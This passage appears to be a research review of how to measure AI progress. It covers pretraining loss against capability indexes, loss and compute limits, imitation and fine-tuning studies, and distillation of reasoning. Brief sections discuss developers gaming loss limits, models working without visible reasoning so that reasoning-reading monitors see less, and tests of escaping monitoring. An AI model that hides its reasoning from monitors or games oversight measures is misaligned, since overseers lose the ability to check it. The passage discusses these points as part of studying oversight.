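In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, as 凤凰网 reports. A forecast that assumed a fixed ratio between the fall in loss and the gain in index points would have predicted too little progress in 2024 and 2025 and too much in 2026.

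Despite the exceptions, the two measures have moved together closely overall. 凤凰网 gives a loss and an index score for ten Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Anthropic's latest unreleased model. A linear fit on loss accounts for about 95% of the variation in their scores. Part of this correlation arises because newer models had both better pretraining and better post-training. But the fit still accounts for about 90% of the variation among the seven models from 2026, whose losses ranged from 0.250 to 0.225. In that group, each 0.01 reduction in loss was associated with about 5.6 more index points.

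When two models have similar losses, the one with the lower loss doesn't always score higher. An unreleased Claude from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower. Loss was therefore a good predictor of capability differences between generations of Claude, but a poor one for neighbouring models.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Closed developers disclosed too few models for anyone to estimate precisely how quickly capability rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models, whose losses anyone with enough hardware can measure. He included every reasoning model with both an index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on the machine. The 19 models in the sample were released from January 2025 to July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

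Ivanov fitted each model's index score to its base model's loss, L, and its release date, t, in years:

$$\text{index} = a + bL + ct.$$

The constant b gives the effect of loss among models released at the same time, and c gives the yearly rise in score among models with equal loss. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Under the index's formula, a gain of 6.9 points would raise a score of 50% to about 63% on WeirdML or 81% on ARC-AGI.

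For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open-weight reasoning models and found that the best scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the two rates gives

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52.$$

Open-weight models would therefore have progressed at about half their actual pace without any improvement in pretraining loss (95% interval 35% to 75%). Dividing by Epoch AI's own estimate for the frontier, 16.6 points a year, would give 42% instead.

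The release date in this regression stands for everything other than loss that improved over time. That includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any tuning of models to the benchmarks in the index. Errors in measuring loss could also inflate the 6.9 points. Newer models tend to have better base models, so if measured loss reflects base model quality only roughly, the regression attributes some of the effect of better pretraining to the release date.

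Other features of the sample could make the estimate too low for closed models. The sample contained only reasoning models, so the regression leaves out the jump in capability that came with the first reasoning models. The three Claude Sonnets gained about 15 points a year at constant loss, over twice Ivanov's estimate, and most of that gain came from a jump of this kind. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers to closed models. Developers under a limit on loss would also put more effort into post-training, which could make capability at a fixed loss rise faster than it has so far.

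### Code, tokenizers and units

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to OpenAI's choice of test text. Developers now train their models on more code, so a later model may predict OpenAI's code better without having improved as much at anything else. The curve would then exaggerate general progress. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) raised the broader problem that a model's loss on one kind of text may not carry over to other kinds, so they built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

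Ivanov tested whether the choice of test text matters by measuring every model's loss on three mixtures, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous material. Each mixture combined three datasets, all newer than the models' training data. A model that did well on one mixture usually did well on the others, and the 52% figure hardly changed. The agreement was weaker for single datasets. This makes Ord's objection less worrying for comparisons among open-weight models, but OpenAI's test set is a single private source that outsiders can't check. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

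The tokenizer may have distorted part of the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, which raises the average loss. Suppose the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to

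$$0.904 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

on GPT-4's scale, an improvement of about 0.05 where the chart shows almost none. The 5% is invented, but an uncorrected change of this kind could explain some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 if they all use the newer tokenizer.

Differences between companies are larger still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, though Claude 1 came out in March 2023 and is far weaker. Percentage changes remove the difference in units. OpenAI's loss fell by about 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's by about 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. These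 similar declines may not mean equal progress, because the lowest achievable loss differs between texts.

A shared test would need to measure loss per byte on text that no developer had trained on. Ivanov's tests on recent text come close to this for open-weight models. Developers of closed models would have to run the test themselves or let an outside evaluator do it.

### Limits on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a policy proposal. Both companies want developers to be able to slow down if their models become hard to control, especially if AI systems begin improving AI without human oversight. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

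If OpenAI had set a limit on pretraining loss at 0.88 in early 2025, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This illustrates the first of Kaplan's three objections, that a limit on loss ignores whatever reinforcement learning adds. The objection is weaker against limits that also use other measurements, as Pachocki proposes. Ivanov's estimate suggests that even an imperfect limit could have a large effect. If the result holds for closed models, a limit on loss could cut the pace of progress by up to about half, with the frontier gaining about 21 index points over three years instead of 40. Ivanov notes that this might be the right amount of slowing.

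Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, record a higher loss, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Adding other training objectives or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format would have a similar effect.

Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to one rare token, which makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each time the token appears, it contributes about 69 to the total, which raises the average loss by

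$$\frac{-\ln(10^{-30})}{1000} \approx 0.069.$$

That would cancel nearly half of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra while barely affecting the model's usefulness.

Developers might not need to cheat to stay within a limit on loss, because customers don't pay for low loss and a company would have little reason to avoid choices that happen to raise it. Making a model score badly on a capability index would hurt the company more, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie.

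As a third objection, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. They might also move ordinary next-token training into fine-tuning, where the cap wouldn't apply.

However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This gives it a reason to worry about better pretraining, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would see less of what it does. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too. The case for a loss limit depends heavily on which danger is greater, and neither company has shown which is.

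### Limits on compute

Existing laws set their thresholds by training compute instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, although it can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

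Regulators can estimate compute before training starts, and different tokenizers or test texts don't affect it. A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach the EU's threshold at about 290 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model, like the larger Olmo 3, would reach it only after 52 trillion tokens.

A compute threshold can still place a weaker model above the line and a stronger one below it. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, nearly four times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and Llama 3.1 at 127.7, with intervals that don't overlap. R1 came out six months later, used a mixture-of-experts design and had much more reinforcement learning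 for reasoning.

The best closed models also need less compute than many people assume. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says many took far less, including some that advanced the frontier. The American thresholds would therefore miss these models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's level. Kaplan thinks better training methods have made total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. He thinks a company might eventually stay at the frontier without ever running a training job above 10²⁶ FLOP.

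A loss limit would avoid this problem because better methods lower the loss whether or not they use more compute. One METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Neither limit would account for a finished model that scores higher because it reasons longer before each answer.

### Wider measures

Kaplan acknowledges that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Companies use large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and a threshold for single training runs can leave out much of this. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. Deciding what counts is difficult, and a company could relabel capability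 research as safety work or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than exempt some that speed up progress. Counting all of a company's compute would be simpler and harder to evade, but would leave less for safety research.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after post-training. These include a capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. In a related plan, developers would wait some days before using a newly trained model for their own capability research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three more measures: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee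 AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

A limit based on an index would have covered o3, but a developer can calculate the index only after post-training, when the model already exists, and it can't include abilities that have no benchmark. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may not reflect a real difference in ability.

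## Fine-tuning experiments judged by people: instructions and imitation

Users notice immediately whether a model does what they ask, but loss and benchmark accuracy may not show it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers fine-tuned models on example answers and asked people to compare the models' responses. Small models did surprisingly well, which started a dispute over whether fine-tuning had made them more capable or only taught them to sound like a good assistant.

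### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was a base model, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and started by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were good answers the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

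The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers from the models, using 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that gives each answer a score r. It learns scores for which

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88%. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned version, because a model that drifts too far may produce answers that the reward model overrates.

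Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although those prompts should have suited GPT-3 better.

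The two models had the same design, so human feedback outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. But the comparison mainly tested how well the models followed requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%, so a small model's weaker recall of facts would matter less here than in the tests of released models described earlier.

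The models people preferred were not always more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the InstructGPT models generally did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered much of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

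### Imitating ChatGPT

Demonstrations and rankings from people are expensive, and by early 2023 developers had found a cheaper source of training data in the outputs of OpenAI's models. Alpaca's developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 of these outputs. Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, and claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. According to The Decoder's *Open-source language models are no match for GPT-4 and co, study says*, a Google engineer warned colleagues that open-source developers could overtake the company.

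Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, tested whether imitation worked as well as it seemed to. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

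For the human evaluation, 71 crowdworkers compared answers from ChatGPT and the imitation models on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. The raters judged about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

However, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on four benchmarks: MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Adding more imitation data hardly changed this, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell. Human ratings also levelled off quickly as the data grew, but a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

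Imitation worked better when it targeted one task. To build a dataset for Natural Questions, the team showed ChatGPT sample questions and answers and had it write 6,000 similar ones. For summarisation, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages, then tested the models on news articles. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions and a score for how many words each news summary shared with a reference summary.

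| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

At 13 billion parameters, targeted imitation closed about 64% of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions and half of the gap on summaries. Gudibande and colleagues describe broad imitation's gains on summaries as slight, but at 7 billion parameters broad data helped almost as much as targeted data.

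The 6,000 short answers probably didn't teach the models many of the facts in the test. They probably taught LLaMA to recall facts it already had and to give them in a few words. Broad imitation may have had the opposite effect, since a conversational answer can be correct without matching the expected words exactly.

The drop on Natural Questions might also reflect a problem with imitation itself. If the teacher's answer contains a fact that the student's base model never learned, fine-tuning rewards the student for stating something it has no basis for, so it may learn to guess. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's John Schulman made this criticism of fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers.

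### How style misled the raters

The imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original LLaMA's did too in 13% of cases. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers before fine-tuning and 99% after only 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both compared two reinforcement learning methods using an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

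A crowdworker can quickly see whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but checking its facts takes time and sometimes expertise. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers and another mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

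The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively. Because this could change the content as well as the tone, they carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

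The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, they were more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though they had been told to judge the facts independently of the question. Asking raters to score correctness separately therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of style.

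For questions with known answers, researchers can compare preferences with accuracy. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general assistant-style answers and another on 1,000 solved maths problems. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to GSM8K questions.

| Fine-tuning examples | Correct answers | GPT-4o preferred |
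|---|---|---|
| General assistant-style answers | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Solved maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o almost always preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other. But on questions that required combining several facts, it more often preferred the more accurate model, which had been trained for that task.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on different datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4's ratings and the number of different tokens in each model's answers. They doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, but its ratings were clearly a poor measure of abilities that don't make an answer longer or more varied.

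Raters can also judge whether each answer is acceptable on its own before choosing between two. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's comparisons favoured a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs over a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But when people judged whether each answer did what the prompt asked without significant errors, the larger model did better.

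### Is a better base model the better investment?

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones. In the first version of their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they called imitation "a false promise" and said that closing the gap with proprietary models would take either better base models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data. In the final version, they took a milder view, saying that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers but falls short of its full promise.

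The experiments support this for broad imitation of ChatGPT by models of up to 13 billion parameters. LLaMA 13B's pretraining used about 6,700 times as many tokens as the largest imitation dataset. The team used only ordinary fine-tuning and simple ways of collecting data. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning with feedback from ChatGPT, or more careful selection of prompts, might work better. They did not test large-scale imitation of long worked reasoning, which Olmo 3's developers later relied on.

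The comparison of base models didn't vary size alone, because the smallest was GPT-2, an older model with a different design and training text. The team used size as a stand-in for base model quality and said that better text or training methods could improve that quality too.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They fine-tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, in the same way and averaged each model's scores on six tests.

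| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The best model scored more than twice as high as the worst, though they were nearly the same size. LLaMA 13B, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 45.2 after the same fine-tuning, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Pretraining each of these two models took about 8 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. The base model mattered a great deal, but parameter count was a poor measure of its quality.

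Whether a larger base model is the "better investment" also depends on cost, which Gudibande and colleagues didn't compare. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining LLaMA at 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion took about 3.8 × 10²² additional FLOP, over 3,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. In the experiments, a larger base model helped more than extra imitation data, but finding out which helps more per dollar would take experiments that divide a fixed budget between the two stages. A developer who downloads someone else's base model, however, doesn't pay for its pretraining.

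Wang and colleagues disputed the claim that imitation teaches only style. They published their results in June 2023, a month after the first version of the imitation study, which they discussed by name. The table shows LLaMA 13B before and after fine-tuning on three datasets. The combined dataset includes the human-written data, ShareGPT conversations and two other sets of GPT outputs.

| Test | Base model | ShareGPT | Human-written | Combined | ChatGPT |
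|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 | 76.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 88.4 |
| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4's preference) | – | 70.5 | 35.0 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

ShareGPT data nearly doubled the maths score, which better style alone is unlikely to explain. The gain on MMLU is less convincing because Wang and colleagues gave the models no example questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Gudibande and colleagues gave five examples and found no gain. Both teams included worked examples in their maths tests, so missing examples don't explain why only one team found an improvement there. Their ShareGPT datasets and training settings differed, but nobody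 isolated the cause.

Human-written data helped more with maths than ShareGPT did, probably because it included worked solutions. One dataset of worked solutions raised the maths score to 40.0 by itself. ShareGPT helped more with programming but hurt performance in languages other than English. Five other datasets of model-written answers lowered the maths score. Having good examples of the skill in the data mattered more than whether a person or a stronger model had written them.

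The two teams agreed on much else. Fine-tuning on the combined data raised MMLU scores by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 0.5 at 65 billion, and the 65-billion-parameter model was still well behind ChatGPT overall. Fine-tuning could therefore improve a weak model considerably, but none of the datasets available in 2023 could substitute for a stronger base model.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

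*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as the first version of the imitation study, made a related argument using data written almost entirely by people. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. If this is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training.

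The team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a story-writing forum and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant. The team used no reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 88% did what the prompt asked and 50% were excellent.

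These products had different base models from LIMA, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fifth comparison comes closer, because the team trained another copy of LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Raters usually preferred LIMA. But LIMA's examples averaged about 750 tokens, while Alpaca's answers averaged about 65. If human raters share the preference for longer answers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4's ratings, some of LIMA's advantage may have come from the length of its answers.

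Zhou and colleagues also tested different data for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the answers for quality raised the score by half a point, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all began with "how to". Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference. In a separate test, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

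Loss predicted these improvements poorly. As fine-tuning continued, LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while the quality of its own answers improved, so the team chose the final version by hand. Earlier, when Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, loss on held-out demonstrations began rising after one pass through the data, but people preferred the models that had trained for longer.

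LIMA's main results are all ratings of helpfulness, the kind of measure that style influences most. They show that 1,000 examples can turn a strong base model into a likeable assistant, but leave open whether more fine-tuning would improve its maths. The researchers also said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with clear right answers. The general examples in their maths comparison were LIMA's own 1,000. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

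$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the team added more. Models with better accuracy before fine-tuning stayed ahead at every amount of data, so these results also support investing in the base model.

Fine-tuning could also help a model use new knowledge. The team taught Llama 3 8B about news events from after its pretraining data ended. A version already trained on multi-step questions used the new facts better than the base model.

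*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined "superficial" more narrowly, as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, the layer that converts its internal activity into probabilities for the next token. Such changes made a base model as safe and non-toxic as a fully post-trained one, but the base model still did worse on maths and TruthfulQA.

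Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measure of information. They asked how short a computer program could be if it had access to a model θ and had to reach a score of δ on a task T:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

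The program can contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples or changes to the parameters, all compressed. If a short program is enough, adapting the model takes little new information. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the team tried many methods and reported the shortest programs they found.

The programs were short. Without them, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Pretraining was essential. The best score the team could get from an untrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

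This is strong evidence that fine-tuning needs to add little information, but it doesn't show that the information concerns only format. A few hundred bytes can also contain an example of how to reason through a problem. The definition is consistent with the earlier finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, because a higher target score may need a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the output layer can extract it. In their tests, changing that layer alone produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

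SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is a possible exception in their results. The best GSM8K score they could get from it was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after. The gain might reflect a new ability, although the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can either make existing behaviour more likely or, if the demonstrations are good enough, teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself.

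Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the results of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including statements containing "not". Several base models nevertheless answered badly until post-training taught them to use the information they already had.

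Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their answers became less accurate on average, although the probes could still distinguish the two kinds of text. In two models whose developers had released versions from each training stage, the change happened during fine-tuning and involved early layers of the network, so it affected more than the wording of the answer.

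Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chat messages it began to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

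## Distillation experiments: imitating a stronger model's reasoning

The imitation datasets of 2023 consisted mostly of finished answers. A student model trained on 17 × 24 with only the answer, 408, has to find its own method. A worked solution also includes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and the final addition, and each of those steps is easy to learn. The student can then write out similar steps for new problems, which lets it use more computation on each answer.

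Guha, Marten and colleagues point out in *OpenThoughts* (2025) that developers could collect such solutions in bulk once models like Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 began showing users their long reasoning. Maths and programming were especially convenient because software can check the answers. Developers can automatically discard wrong solutions and test the student without relying on raters, who may mistake a confident style for accuracy.

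### From problems to a fine-tuned student

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes how the company collected problems in maths, programming, science and logic and had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each. Software checked the answers where it could. For other problems, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, compared each solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek discarded solutions that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read.

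Sampling several solutions per problem lets the dataset include hard problems. If the teacher solves a problem only 25% of the time, eight attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Checking the final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, though, because two errors can cancel out or the teacher can guess correctly.

This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, about 29 times as much text as the largest dataset in the False Promise study. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes through the data. It did not train these models with reinforcement learning afterwards.

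Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. Training R1 and R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took a combined 142,000 GPU hours. Neither figure includes the pretraining of their base model.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason equally well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for over 5 million attempts in total. The table compares the resulting model with the same base model fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and with R1, which has 671 billion total parameters.

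| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths contest) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier contest problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models share a base model, so post-training accounts for the difference. AIME has only 30 problems, but DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each, and the 25.6-point gap is far too large to be sampling luck.

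The two methods had unequal resources, because the distilled model benefited from all of DeepSeek's work on R1, while the other model had to develop good reasoning without a stronger model to imitate. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more efficient choice for small models, but that progress beyond the best existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

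A better reinforcement learning recipe can also put the reinforcement-learned model ahead of the distilled one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled model with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which another team trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. DAPO averaged 93.6% on three maths tests and the distilled model 91.4%. A third model, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored 85.1%, possibly because its training problems were too easy. All three tests are much easier than AIME, so DAPO's two-point lead may not carry over to harder problems. But DeepSeek's result depends on how good its own reinforcement learning run was.

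Size still mattered among the distilled models. Trained on the same 800,000 samples, the Qwen students scored 28.9 on AIME at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 at 7 billion, 69.7 at 14 billion and 72.6 at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0, slightly below a Qwen student less than half its size. The smallest student's result on AIME, a maths contest, overstates its general ability. The model beat GPT-4o there by almost 20 points but scored 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9.

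### A thousand examples or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how little data would be enough. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoned solution to each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with longer solutions. The final set had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects, including 384 that the team took directly from sources it trusted.

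Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, or from 8 problems to 15. To test the selection, the team trained other copies on different subsets of the same pool.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
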